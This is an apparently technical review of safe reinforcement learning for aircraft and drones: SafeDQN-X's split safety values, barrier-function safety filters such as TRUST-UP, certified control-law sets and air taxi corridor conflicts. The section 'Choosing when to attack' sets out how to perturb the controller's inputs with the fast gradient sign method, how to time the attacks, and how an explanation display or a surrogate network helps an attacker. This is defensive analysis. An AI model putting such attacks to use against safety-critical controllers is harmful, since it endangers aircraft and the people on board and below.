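In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars studied learners whose values are added up by a central program, and found that learning separately in this way leads to suboptimal behaviour overall. The joint policy is best if each part learns from the action actually taken next. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, who developed the split to explain decisions, point out that many earlier algorithms produced inconsistent parts. Hermans adopted their remedy, in which every part assumes the next action a′ with the highest *total* value. Wang and colleagues' published update formula does not specify a′, so it is unclear whether their two values are based on the same future actions.

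### A rule that ranks risk

SafeDQN-X selects an action in three steps:

1. It averages the safety values of all the actions available in the current state.
2. It discards every action whose safety value is below that average.
3. Of the remaining actions, it takes the one with the highest total of safety and goal value.

Here is an invented example with three actions instead of nine:

| | Left | Keep heading | Right |
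|---|---|---|---|
| Safety value | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Goal value | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Total | −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

The average safety value is −0.6. The rule discards "left" but retains "keep", which is exactly at the average. "Keep" has the highest total, so the rule picks it even though "right" has half the expected penalty.

A plain DQN would also have picked "keep", so the rule makes no difference here. It would matter if the goal values of "left" and "keep" were swapped. "Left" would then have the highest total, 0.0, and a plain DQN would pick it, steering toward the greatest danger. The rule would exclude "left" and pick "right", with a total of −0.2.

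The example also shows that whether one action is acceptable depends heavily on the safety values of the others. Suppose the safety value of "left" improves from −0.9 to −0.5. The average rises to −0.47, which puts "keep" below it even though the value of "keep" has not changed, and the rule now picks "right". "Keep" was acceptable before only because the low value of "left" pulled the average down.

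The rule therefore ranks actions by risk but doesn't limit how risky an allowed action can be. If all three actions were almost certain to end in a collision, with safety values of −0.99, −0.96 and −0.93, the rule would still allow at least one. In an empty sky, it would reject actions over differences too small to matter. A fixed limit, such as "no action with a safety value below −0.05", would cap the estimated risk, but in the example it would reject all three actions and leave the aircraft with none. Wang and colleagues chose the average for this reason and because the safety values drift during training, which makes a good fixed limit hard to find.

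Even a fixed limit would not translate directly into a probability of collision. Ignoring the discount, a safety value of −0.6 could mean a 60% chance of a collision, or no chance of a collision and an average of 1.2 time steps in conflict. The test results suggest that conflict penalties do add up in this way. On ten routes, the plain DQN's average total reward was −0.63, although 85% of its flights reached the target. If only collisions and steps had been penalized, the average would have been about 0.68.

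### Fewer collisions, longer flights

Wang and colleagues tested four models on the same 500 random scenarios with five routes and another 500 with ten. Models with "Safe" in their name have the split values and the selection rule, and those with "X" have the three-neighbour view.

| Model | Collisions, 5 routes | Collisions, 10 routes | Average steps to target, 5 routes | Average steps to target, 10 routes |
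|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5.2% | 15.0% | 207 | 203 |
| SafeDQN | 3.0% | 11.8% | 316 | 325 |
| DQN-X | 7.0% | 11.8% | 214 | 217 |
| SafeDQN-X | 0.6% | 2.0% | 321 | 316 |

SafeDQN-X had 3 collisions in 500 flights on five routes, compared with 26 for the plain DQN. On ten routes it had 10, compared with 75. It also had far fewer conflicts. However, its flights took about 55% longer, and on five routes 2.6% of them ran out of time before reaching the target, compared with 0.6% for the plain DQN. Its advantage shrank in denser traffic, and with more than 20 routes it no longer had far fewer conflicts than the plain DQN.

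Collisions dropped sharply only when the split and the rule were combined with the X features. On ten routes, SafeDQN, which adds only the split and the rule, reduced collisions from 75 to 59, and DQN-X, which adds only the X features, did the same. On five routes, DQN-X had more collisions than the version with neither change, 35 instead of 26, though a difference of nine flights may be chance. The delay comes almost entirely from the split and the rule, which lengthened flights by about half with or without the X features. On ten routes, SafeDQN took 325 steps to reach the target, compared with 217 for DQN-X.

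Wang and colleagues' comparison cannot establish their conclusion that a local view works better than a global one. The X models see only three neighbours, but they also trained with a random number of routes, whereas the other models trained with a fixed number. Training on varied traffic might explain the improvement just as well.

The "Safe" models likewise combine two changes, splitting the value between two networks and adding a rule that discards actions. If both networks learned their values perfectly, their total would equal the plain DQN's Q, and picking the action with the highest total would produce exactly the plain DQN's behaviour. The split can therefore improve the policy only by making it easier to learn, and any other benefit has to come from the rule. Wang and colleagues did not test the split without the rule.

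The average scores suggest that learning played a part. SafeDQN-X earned an average total reward of 0.82 on five routes and 0.50 on ten, compared with 0.43 and −0.63 for the plain DQN. The plain DQN trains to maximise this same reward, apart from the discount, so it had evidently learned its task poorly. Training the plain DQN for longer or penalising collisions more heavily might have closed some of the gap, but the study tested neither. It also doesn't report how much the results vary when the training is repeated, and 500 flights are far too few to establish collision rates as low as aviation requires.

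### Reading the two values

To explain a decision, Wang and colleagues draw three heat maps of the nine actions, one for the goal value, one for the safety value and one for the total. In the first of their two examples, the aircraft has plenty of room. No action leads to a conflict, so the safety values are nearly equal and the goal values determine the choice, which is to speed up and turn right. In the second, other aircraft are close. Speeding up and turning left, towards the target, has the highest goal value but a low safety value. Turning right has the highest safety value. SafeDQN-X speeds up and holds its heading, an action with neither the highest goal value nor the highest safety value.

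The separate values show an observer that the aircraft is flying straight on as a compromise between progress and safety, which a single value would hide. Saulières describes a more compact form of the same idea, the *reward difference explanation*, which compares two actions part by part. In the invented example above, "keep" scores 0.8 higher than "right" on the goal and 0.3 lower on safety. A pilot can understand this trade-off at once and may well object to it.

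This explanation is faithful in that it shows the numbers SafeDQN-X used to choose an action. But Wang and colleagues go too far in calling the design "fully explainable", because the heat maps do not show which of the three intruders made a left turn dangerous or how the network arrived at its estimate. The maps of totals can also mislead when the rule has discarded the action with the highest total, unless the display marks discarded actions.

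A more serious problem is that one of the reported safety values cannot be a true expected return. The safety network also returns a value for the state as a whole, which in this design equals the safety value of the best available action. Wang and colleagues report 0.1352 for the roomy situation and −0.0013 for the crowded one, and call this an accurate measure of safety. But the safety part of the reward consists only of penalties, so its expected sum cannot be positive.

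The order of the two values is right, but their size means little. Taken literally, −0.0013 corresponds to a collision risk of about 0.13% if the aircraft makes the safest choice. If the network overestimates both situations equally, the true value of the crowded one is −0.1365 or lower, at least a hundred times worse than the network's estimate. An error that affects all actions in a state equally does not change which actions the selection rule allows, because the average shifts with them, but it does mislead a pilot who reads the value as a level of risk.

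Hermans had already found the same kind of impossible value in the policy that resolves conflicts between two aircraft in the BlueSky simulator by changing the heading of one of them. The policy has separate values for losing separation, for the number of heading changes and for straying from the direct course. Forty seconds into one test, the value for losing separation was positive, although its only reward is a penalty of 100. Following a similar finding by Juozapaitis and colleagues, Hermans points to the Adam optimiser, a standard method for adjusting a network's weights. Training with Adam can produce small positive values for bad actions early on, and these errors then spread because the network uses its own estimates as targets. Wang and colleagues also trained with Adam, so their impossible value may have the same cause.

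The impossible value helps an engineer find a fault in training that a combined value would have hidden, because a positive total looks normal when the reward includes a bonus for arriving. Hermans doubted that the fault would have been found without the split. The separate values also showed that the policy gave more weight to issuing few commands than to flying a short route, which a designer could correct by changing the reward. But Hermans acknowledged that training remained unstable and that the separate values were not accurate enough to show to air traffic controllers as quantities such as extra distance flown.

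Neither Hermans nor Wang and colleagues tested their explanations on people. The best evidence that people can use split values comes from outside aviation. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked participants to work out the priorities of different trained policies. Split values generally helped more than a summary of how the policy behaved in decisive situations, though the summary gave some further help when the policies differed only slightly. This result supports giving split values to an engineer who is comparing two versions of a policy, but a pilot with two seconds to decide whether to intervene has a different task.

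Later aviation studies have mostly applied the idea outside air traffic control. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control through Reward Decomposition* applies it to controlling a single aircraft, and *Towards Global Explainability of Artificial Intelligence Agent Tactics in Close Air Combat* (2024) applies it to simulated dogfights. In air traffic control, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained a DQN to steer one aircraft around one no-fly zone. The only explanations they show are saliency maps. Their conclusion names reward decomposition, but their introduction lists it as planned work. Hamm (2026), in *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control*, uses Shapley values, saliency maps and heat maps of actions.

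### Choosing when to attack

The split also gives an attacker two separate targets. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker can slightly change the numbers the policy receives and knows the networks well enough to calculate which changes do the most harm. They use the *fast gradient sign method*:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(x)\bigr)$$

Here x is the observation and J is a score that rises as the network's preference for its current best action weakens. The sign of each entry in the gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether raising or lowering that input would increase J. The attacker uses only these signs and moves every input by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases J.

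Small input changes can reverse a decision because their effects add up. Suppose that the network scores "right" 0.5 higher than "keep" and that changing any of its 20 inputs by one unit shifts this margin by 1. Changing one input by 0.03 shifts the margin by only 0.03, but changing all 20 by that amount, each in the direction that favors "keep", shifts it by 0.6 and reverses the decision. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel out.

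An attacker who wants to avoid detection will also attack as rarely as possible. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, illustrated the idea with the video game Pong. Disturbing the player while the ball is far from the paddle achieves nothing, but a small disturbance just before the ball arrives makes the player miss. Their method converts the Q values into probabilities and attacks only when the gap between the most and least likely action exceeds a threshold:

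$$p(s) = \max_a P(a \mid s) - \min_a P(a \mid s), \qquad P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

The safety values −0.9, −0.6 and −0.3 give probabilities of 0.24, 0.32 and 0.44, a gap of 0.20 between the highest and lowest. In open sky the safety values are almost equal and the gap is close to zero, so the attacker waits. Lin and colleagues found that in five Atari games this timing did as much damage as attacking at every step, with a quarter as many attacks.

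Wang and colleagues obtained a similar result for SafeDQN-X on ten routes. With ε = 0.03, well-timed attacks on 25% of the steps raised the collision rate as much as attacks on every step. For conflicts, flight time and flights that ran out of time, attacking 10% of the steps was enough to match the effect of attacking them all. Attacks through the safety network increased collisions and conflicts but hardly affected flight time. Attacks through the goal network increased both flight time and collisions, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the aircraft spending longer in traffic.

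When Wang and colleagues tried well-timed attacks on all four models, only SafeDQN-X got markedly worse as the attacks became more frequent. The plain models have no separate safety value for an attacker to target. SafeDQN has one, but the researchers think it is too inaccurate to reveal the critical moments. On this account, attacks can be timed best against SafeDQN-X because its safety value identifies danger most accurately. The comparison needs care, because a policy that starts with a 2% collision rate has more room to deteriorate than one that starts at 15%.

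The attack is also stronger than most real attackers could manage. It changes all 20 inputs at once, including the target's position, which the aircraft does not receive from anyone else's transmissions. Because the ownship's speed and heading follow from its velocity, shifting each input independently can produce a speed that does not match the velocity, which a simple check might catch. False positions for the intruders would be harder to notice.

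### Open explanations, closed internals

Wang and colleagues conclude that a controller should be "transparent to explanation but encapsulated to usage", meaning that people should be able to see why it acts as it does, but outsiders should not have access to the network. This would make the attack harder, because calculating the gradient requires the network's weights.

However, the explanation can also help an attacker. The safety heat map shows the same probabilities that the timing formula uses, so anyone who can see the display, or intercept the data behind it, can tell when to attack from the difference between the highest and lowest cells. To work out which way to change the inputs, an attacker could train a similar network and use it to calculate changes that might also work on the original. Wang and colleagues have published their source code, which would make this easier for SafeDQN-X.

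Keeping the internals secret from everyone would also hide them from the people who have to check them. Researchers could produce the proofs and counterexamples for ACAS Xu only because they had its networks' weights. The advice is more workable if it means that the manufacturer withholds the weights from the public but gives them to the regulator and accident investigators.

Secrecy does not protect against faulty sensors, which can produce harmful inputs without an attacker. Zongo and colleagues address the weakness itself by training drone policies against worst-case errors in position data. An engineer could also use verification to check whether any change of up to 0.03 in the inputs makes SafeDQN-X abandon a necessary turn in a given situation. Each of its two networks has 224 hidden neurons, in layers of 128, 64 and 32, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network. The averaging in the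 selection rule is linear, so a verifier could include it along with both networks. Wang and colleagues did not attempt such verification.

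## A barrier-function filter around a pursuing drone

SafeDQN-X only ranks actions by their estimated danger. A safety filter built on a *control barrier function* sets an absolute limit, which it computes from the aircraft's position and speed rather than from a learned estimate. *TRUST-UP* (Deng, Lyu and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) puts such a filter around a policy that steers a drone to follow a moving target. The drone has to avoid obstacles and keep the target within sensor range, and sometimes no action does both.

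### Limiting the approach to a boundary

A control barrier function h(x) turns the state x into a number that is zero or positive when the state is safe. If a drone must stay 2 m away from an obstacle, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus 2 m. At 10 m, h is 8 m, and at 1.5 m it is −0.5 m, so the drone has left the safe set.

It is not enough to check that h is positive now, because a drone with 0.1 m to spare and a speed of 6 m/s will cross the boundary whatever it does next. The filter therefore limits how fast h may fall:

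$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and the engineer chooses α, a positive number called a *gain*. With α = 1 per second, the drone may approach at up to 8 m/s when it has 8 m to spare, at up to 1 m/s when it has 1 m, and not at all once it reaches the boundary. Under this rule h never falls below h(0)e^(−αt), which shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so the safe set is forward invariant.

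This condition is enough for a drone that reaches any commanded velocity at once. A real drone has to accelerate or brake first, and acceleration does not appear in ḣ. Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, works through the standard solution, which is to apply the same idea twice. A second function measures how well the drone meets the first condition:

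$$\psi = \dot h + \alpha_1 h$$

Limiting the fall of ψ in the same way, with ψ̇ ≥ −α₂ψ, gives the second-order condition:

$$\ddot h + (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)\,\dot h + \alpha_1\alpha_2\,h \ge 0$$

The term ḧ depends on the drone's acceleration, so the filter can now act on it. If h and ψ are both non-negative at the start and the condition holds from then on, both stay non-negative. The initial requirement on ψ excludes drones that are outside the boundary but already approaching it too fast.

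### The nearest safe action

Suppose the drone is 10 m from the obstacle and flies straight at it at 6 m/s, with both gains equal to 1. Then h = 8, ḣ = −6 and ψ = 2, so the guarantee covers this starting point. If the drone brakes at a m/s², ḧ equals a, and the condition becomes

$$a - 2 \times 6 + 8 \ge 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a \ge 4.$$

The filter demands at least 4 m/s² of braking. Within that limit it stays as close as possible to what the policy wanted, by solving a *quadratic program*:

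$$\min_{u}\; \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the barrier condition and the limits on } u$$

Here u is the acceleration the drone will actually apply. If the policy commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² towards the obstacle and 2 m/s² to the left, the filter replaces the first component with 4 m/s² of braking and leaves the second unchanged, because the condition constrains only acceleration along the line to the obstacle. If the policy already commands 5 m/s² of braking, the filter changes nothing.

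If the drone can brake at no more than 3 m/s², no action satisfies the condition, and the program is *infeasible*. The drone could still avoid a collision, because braking at 3 m/s² would stop it within 6 m, leaving 2 m of its 8 m. The barrier condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary, and how much braking it requires depends on the gains. With both gains at 1.5, the filter would not require any braking yet. But if the policy left all the braking to the filter, the required braking would exceed 3 m/s² within half a second, and the program would become infeasible.

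The guarantee also depends on the choice of h. Rahmadiansah and Deng and colleagues use squared distances, so h in this example would be 10² − 2² = 96. With a gain of 1, the guarantee would then cover a drone 10 m away only if it approached at 4.8 m/s or less.

In Rahmadiansah's simulation with three obstacles, a conventional controller follows a planned path that comes too close to two of them, and the filter steers the drone clear. When the program has no solution, the drone applies the original command, capped at the drone's acceleration limit. With a limit of 0.5 m/s², this happened at 352 time steps, or about 3.5 seconds of a 22-second flight, and the drone ended up well inside an obstacle. With a limit of 0.75 m/s², the program always had a solution and the drone kept the required clearance.

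The failed flight also followed the planned path more closely than any successful flight, because the drone detoured so little. An engineer who chose the filter's setting by tracking error would have picked the worst one.

In the successful flights, the drone came within about a millimetre of the boundary. This is typical of a filter that changes the command as little as possible, since it lets the drone fly up to the limit. The boundary already included a safety margin of 0.45 m, and any sensor error or delay would have used up some of it.

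### Three constraints on a pursuer

In TRUST-UP, each pursuing drone has its own target, which is another drone. The pursuer is at position x, its target at q, and any other drone or obstacle at p. Its control input is u. Three kinds of constraint apply:

- **Collision:** ‖x − p‖² − r² ≥ 0. The pursuer keeps at least the distance r from every obstacle and every other drone, including its target.
- **Sensing range:** R² − ‖x − q‖² ≥ 0. The pursuer stays within the distance R of its target.
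- **Thrust:** κ² − ‖u‖² ≥ 0. The control input stays below a limit κ.

In the simulations, r is 0.5 and R is 1, in unspecified units. The pursuer therefore has to stay inside a shell 0.5 units thick around its target while the target manoeuvres.

Filters usually impose fixed limits on the action. Deng and colleagues treat u as part of the state instead, and let the policy and the filter choose its rate of change, v. The limit on u then becomes a barrier function like the other two, and it can vary during the flight:

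$$\kappa = c + \frac{1}{(\|x-q\|^2 - \ell^2)^2 + \epsilon}$$

The constants c, ℓ and ε are positive. Most of the time κ is close to c, which stops the policy from making violent moves. As the distance to the target approaches ℓ, κ rises towards c + 1/ε, so the drone can react more strongly when it is about to lose its target. A real motor's maximum output is fixed, so the motors must be able to deliver this higher value at any time.

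This design avoids the kind of infeasibility in the braking example only by leaving out the limit that caused it. In the equations, u acts directly on the drone's velocity, so the "thrust" constraint works more like a speed limit. The acceleration is v, and the program does not cap how hard v may brake. In the example, where no solution existed, TRUST-UP would command 4 m/s² of braking, which a drone capable of only 3 m/s² could not achieve.

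### Wind and moving neighbours

The filter must also account for disturbances such as wind. Deng and colleagues describe each disturbance as a known function of the drone's position multiplied by an unknown constant. In flight, an estimator compares the drone's recent movement with the model's prediction and adjusts its estimate of the constant. It also keeps an upper bound on the estimate's error, and this bound shrinks as informative data come in. The filter assumes the worst case within the bound, so it restricts the policy more at first and less as the estimate improves.

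In the simulations, the disturbances are the sine and cosine of the drone's position, each with a constant of 1. Deng and colleagues argue that this represents urban wind adequately because the disturbance changes as the drone moves. But a hovering drone would encounter a steady wind. The error bound does not cover gusts, because they vary with time in a pattern nobody knows in advance.

Deng and colleagues assume upper limits on the other drones' speed and acceleration, but their published collision condition uses only the acceleration limit. Their derivation drops the term that contains the other drone's velocity, which is valid only if that drone is not approaching. As a result, the condition for a hovering pursuer is the same whether its neighbour is hovering or flying straight at it. An engineer could fix this by subtracting a worst-case speed term, as the paper does in the thrust constraint,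 but the filter would then intervene earlier and have fewer actions to choose from.

### What the switch tells an observer

At each step, TRUST-UP checks whether the policy's action satisfies all the constraints. If it does, the action goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the filter solves the quadratic program and replaces the action with the solution. Deng and colleagues say that this switching makes the program easier to satisfy and the decisions transparent.

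The first claim is hard to accept, because the drone flies the same way with or without the switch. The quadratic program already returns the policy's action whenever that action is safe, and the switch passes the same program to the solver when it is unsafe. The switch does save the computing time for programs whose answer is already known.

The switch provides a simple and faithful explanation of whether the policy or the filter is in command. When the filter takes over, a supervisor learns that the policy was about to break a constraint. An investigator could use a log of these takeovers to find the situations that the policy handles badly. The takeover signal doesn't show which constraint was at stake, but the solver could. Its solution includes a multiplier for each constraint, similar to the λ used in training, and a positive multiplier marks a constraint that is restricting the policy.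 "Filter in command: obstacle ahead" would be more useful to a pilot than "filter in command", though neither message explains why the policy chose the unsafe action.

Deng and colleagues also argue that people need more space around them than objects do, and call this larger distance a "trust radius". However, their equations use the same r for everything the pursuer must avoid, and their simulation includes no people. They also did not ask anyone whether a drone with this filter feels safer or whether its behaviour is easier to understand.

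### A theorem that assumes its conclusion

The central theorem of the paper says that the quadratic program always has exactly one solution, provided that all the barrier functions are positive at the start. It relies on an assumption that in every state in which the drone operates, at least one action satisfies all the constraints together. But this is just what it means for the program to have a solution. (That there is only one follows from basic geometry, because the allowed actions form a convex set, which has a single point nearest to the policy's action.)

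The proof does not establish the assumption either. It considers three cases, in each of which only one kind of constraint (collision, sensing or thrust) is active. It leaves out the dangerous case, in which two kinds are active at once.

The drone from the braking example shows how this can happen. It still has to brake at 4 m/s² or more to avoid the obstacle, but now it is also chasing a target in the same direction, beyond the obstacle. The target is 4 m inside the sensing limit and pulling away at 1 m/s. With h as the remaining 4 m and both gains equal to 1, braking at a m/s² gives

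$$-a - 2 \times 1 + 4 \ge 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a \le 2.$$

Each constraint can be satisfied in many ways by itself, but no braking rate is both at least 4 and at most 2. More powerful motors would not help. Swerving would not help at this instant either, because both constraints involve only the acceleration along the line through the drone, the obstacle and the target.

*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) gives an exact test for such conflicts. No action satisfies all the constraints exactly when they can be added together, with non-negative weights, so that the action cancels out and a false statement remains. Here the constraints are a − 4 ≥ 0 and 2 − a ≥ 0. Adding them removes a and leaves −2 ≥ 0, which is false.

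The risk is well known for designs like TRUST-UP. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026), which also treats the control input as part of the state, warns that a program combining a state constraint and an input constraint may have no solution even if each constraint can be satisfied on its own.

*Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions* (Yang and He, 2026) constructs a case in which a drone must stay within radio range of two ground stations 200 m apart. As the drone flies away from both at about 20 m/s, it can stay in range of either station by braking and veering towards it, but it cannot veer towards both at once. An ordinary filter finds a solution at the current step and applies it, but half a second later no solution exists.

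Yang and He's remedy is a controller that looks one step ahead, computing how much room the constraints would leave under each of nine candidate commands. It then picks the command closest to the original among those that preserve a chosen margin. They also tested it with four drones that had to maintain both radio contact and separation. In a demanding task, the ordinary filter ran out of solutions in all 20 flights, whereas the look-ahead controller completed all 20. The look-ahead controller first intervened one to two seconds before the ordinary filter failed. This is good evidence that acting early helps, but looking one step ahead does not prove that a solution will exist at every later step.

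In some cases, engineers can also prove before flight that the constraints are compatible. *From Vertices to Convex Hulls* (Mousavi, Tan and Ames, 2026) gives conditions under which checking the corners of a region of states is enough to prove compatibility everywhere inside it. A similar result for the pursuit task would prove what Deng and colleagues assume. Conflicts between constraints become more likely when several aircraft each add their own, as they do where air taxis merge.

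### Between two time steps

The guarantee requires the barrier condition to hold at every instant, but the TRUST-UP simulation solves the program once every 0.1 seconds and applies the result until the next step. Even if the program has a solution at every step, the condition may fail between steps.

Suppose, for example, that a drone controls its velocity directly and is exactly 1 unit from its target, at the limit of sensing range. It moves at 1 unit per second, at right angles to the line between them. Its distance to the target is not changing at that instant, so it meets the first-order condition. But if it holds its course for 0.1 seconds, it ends up 1.005 units away, outside the safe set.

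*Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) shows how to close this gap. The filter must satisfy a stricter condition at each step, with a margin that covers the worst that could happen before the next step. In the paper's least demanding version, the margin is half the time step multiplied by a bound on how quickly the rate of change of h can change. Deng and colleagues add no such margin, so their theorem does not apply to the controller they simulated.

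The filter is fast enough to run with much shorter time steps. Solving the program took an average of 0.597 ms, less than 1/160 of the time step, compared with 0.695 ms for an existing barrier-function filter. An onboard processor would probably be slower than the simulation computer, but solving could take many times longer and still fit within a step. Delivery drones that decide once a second and do not know their exact position need a filter designed for discrete steps from the outset.

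### Two pursuers, two obstacles

Deng and colleagues tested TRUST-UP with two pursuers, two targets and two spherical obstacles. The targets flew in circles in the first test and in figure eights in the second, and each test lasted 600 steps. In both tests, the filtered pursuers stayed within sensing range of their targets, avoided the obstacles and kept their control inputs below the limit.

Without the filter, one pursuer hit an obstacle on the circular course and both lost their targets. On the figure-of-eight course, the two unfiltered pursuers came within 0.282 units of each other, below the minimum of 0.5. At the same step of the filtered flight, they were 0.516 units apart.

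That leaves only 0.016 units to spare. The targets reach about 1.1 units per second, so a pursuer keeping up with them can cover 0.11 units in one time step, about seven times the spare distance. The filter kept the drones apart in this flight, but with such a small margin, the result is not good evidence that it would do so in others, because the continuous-time guarantee does not cover what happens between steps.

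The comparison also favours the filter because the policy had trained without obstacles or disturbances, and its reward depended only on its distance from the target. It therefore had no opportunity to learn to avoid an obstacle or the other pursuer. Deng and colleagues describe the training as a failure and attribute this to the difficulty of balancing several safety constraints. The result shows that the filter can compensate for a poor policy, but not how the system compares with a policy trained to avoid collisions, such as the constrained quadrotor policy of Tan and colleagues.

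The policy's contribution is also unclear. The sensing constraint already forces the pursuer to follow its target, so the filter might sustain the pursuit without the policy. The paper does not test the filter with the policy's action set to zero, which would settle this. It also does not report a simpler measure, how often the filter overrode the policy.

### A filter for a policy from emptier surroundings

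Naeem and Haque (2026), in *Zero-Shot, Safe and Time-Efficient UAV Navigation via Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, also add a barrier-function filter after training, but their policy does learn to avoid obstacles. It trains in a large area with 25 obstacles. In the test, it has to cross a much smaller area with 50 obstacles, where they are 200 times as dense, without further training. The policy commands a velocity, so the first-order barrier condition is enough.

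Their program makes obstacle avoidance a hard constraint. Getting steadily closer to the goal and staying inside the test area are soft constraints, which the drone may violate for a penalty. When progress conflicts with safety, as in the cases that defeat TRUST-UP, the drone therefore gives up progress.

These are the results over 100 simulated flights for each entry:

| Design | Fixed goal: reached | Fixed goal: collided | Fixed goal: left the area | Moving goal: reached | Moving goal: collided | Moving goal: left the area |
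|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 73 | 4 | 22 | 79 | 3 | 10 |
| Policy with progress condition | 75 | 24 | 1 | 59 | 38 | 3 |
| Policy with full filter | 99 | 1 | 0 | 98 | 2 | 0 |
| Full filter, no speed limit | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The full filter raised the success rate considerably, mainly because the drone stopped leaving the test area or running out of time. The policy alone collided in 7 of 200 flights and the filtered one in 3, a difference too small to be sure that the filter reduced collisions. The barrier condition mostly prevented collisions that the progress condition would otherwise have caused by pulling the drone straight towards its goal.

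A hard constraint should prevent every collision, and the last row suggests why this one did not. Naeem and Haque show that the drone must be able to fly at least as fast as the obstacle moves and grows. The obstacle can grow because the filter has no direct information about the real obstacles and draws one circle around all the nearby points that its laser scanner detects. When a second obstacle comes into range, the circle can suddenly expand and its centre can jump, faster than any realistic drone could fly. A drone flying between two obstacles may even be inside the circle, which the filter counts as unsafe although the way ahead is free. Removing the speed limit eliminated the collisions in simulation, but real drones always have a top speed.

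### Choosing among certified control laws

The other alternative is to certify a set of control laws in advance and let the policy choose only among them, which removes the need for a filter in flight. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026), Tsai, Zahed and colleagues certify 81 such laws. Each is a conventional controller that steers a quadrotor along a planned path to a hovering point, and they differ in how strongly they correct errors. The policy picks one every 0.1 seconds.

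The certificate is a function of the tracking error z, which contains 14 numbers such as the deviations in position and velocity:

$$V(z) = z^{\top} P z$$

The matrix P turns these 14 numbers into a single measure, V, of how far the drone is from its plan. Tsai and colleagues look for one P for which all 81 laws push V down whenever it reaches a certain limit. If they find one, V can never exceed the limit, whichever laws the policy picks and in whatever order. Even a policy that chooses at random is safe in this sense, so the policy can explore freely during training.

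Because all the laws share the same P, a single certificate guarantees safety even when the policy switches between them. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026), an earlier version of the work, gave each law its own certificate, which guarantees safety only as long as the drone stays with one law. An error that is shrinking by one law's measure may be growing by another's, so switching at the wrong moments can make the error grow even though every law is stable by itself. The earlier version had no safety violations in 40 simulated flights with random switching, but its proof did not rule them out.

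Requiring a shared certificate narrows the choice of laws. Tsai and colleagues assembled another 81 laws that differed more from one another. Each was stable, but the same search found no shared certificate. In normal conditions, a policy using these laws flew as safely as the certified one. When sensor readings arrived 60 ms late, it stayed safe in only 2% of flights, while the certified policy stayed safe in all of them. The certificate does not explain this difference, because it assumes no delay. The uncertified set also contained more aggressive laws, which tend to perform badly when information arrives late.

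Learning brought only a small benefit. The policy reduced the average hovering error by 18%, from 13.3 mm to 10.9 mm, compared with always using the middle one of the 81 laws. There was little room for improvement because the policy had so few choices, all of them safe.

Under this guarantee, "safe" means only that the drone stays close to its planned path, so it avoids obstacles only if the path clears them with enough room for the permitted error. The proof assumes an exact model of the drone and motors that never reach their limits. Simulated flights in winds of up to 3 m/s remained safe even though these assumptions no longer held. With a sensor delay of 100 ms, no policy remained safe, whether or not its laws were certified.

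## Air taxis merging into shared corridors

Many plans for air taxis put them in *corridors*, fixed lanes through the air between landing sites. Where several routes join one corridor, an aircraft must keep clear of several others at once, and each one adds a constraint to its safety filter. In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) study what happens when these constraints conflict. They train a policy to keep aircraft from bunching up and add a safety filter that separates them two at a time.

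TCAS and ACAS X are designed on the assumption that a conflict involves at most two aircraft, and planning further ahead normally keeps traffic thin enough for this to be true. Dense air taxi traffic could make that assumption false, especially if central traffic control failed. Choi and colleagues simulate this kind of emergency.

### Safe in pairs but not as three

Suppose air taxis A, B and C fly in single file, with A in front. They must stay at least 457 m (1,500 feet) apart. As in the study, they can fly at 30 to 90 m/s, speed up at no more than 2 m/s² and slow down at no more than 1 m/s². A is flying at 30 m/s, B at 60 m/s and C at 90 m/s, and both gaps are 660 m. To keep the arithmetic simple, none of them turns.

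- **A and B alone:** B is gaining on A at 30 m/s. If A speeds up and B brakes, they reach the same speed after 10 seconds, and the gap has shrunk by 150 m to 510 m.
- **B and C alone:** The numbers are the same, except that B speeds up and C brakes.
- **A and C alone:** C is gaining at 60 m/s. If A speeds up and C brakes, the distance between them shrinks from 1,320 m to 720 m.

Each pair is safe by itself. With all three in the air, B needs 457 m on each side, so A and C have to be at least 914 m apart, but they can get only 720 m apart. B would have to both brake for A and speed up for C, so whatever it does, it comes too close to one of them.

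Real aircraft can also turn, but turning does not always keep them separated. In an example from the study, an air taxi meets two others about 1.3 and 1.4 km ahead, one coming head-on and the other at an angle. Any two of the aircraft could stay separated if the third were absent, but when all three manoeuvre to avoid each other, they still violate the minimum distance. Researchers call a state a *leaky corner* when it belongs to the safe set of every pair but not to the safe set of the group.

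Computing the safe set of the group directly is possible in principle, but it quickly requires too much computation as the group grows. Five numbers describe the relative state of two air taxis: two for relative position, one for relative heading and one for each speed. Describing three air taxis takes nine. On a grid with 50 values for each number, three air taxis require 6.25 million times as many cells as two.

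Unlike air taxis in forward flight, some drones can stop in mid-air to avoid a collision. But stopping can end in gridlock, with each drone's filter keeping it back from a waypoint that the others are also trying to reach.

### A filter for two aircraft

In flight, each aircraft's policy proposes a turn rate and an acceleration. The filter then picks the most urgent neighbour and, if necessary, changes the proposed action so that the aircraft stays clear of it.

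The filter relies on a function V, computed before flight. For any relative state s of two aircraft, V(s) is the closest they will ever come if both do their best to stay apart:

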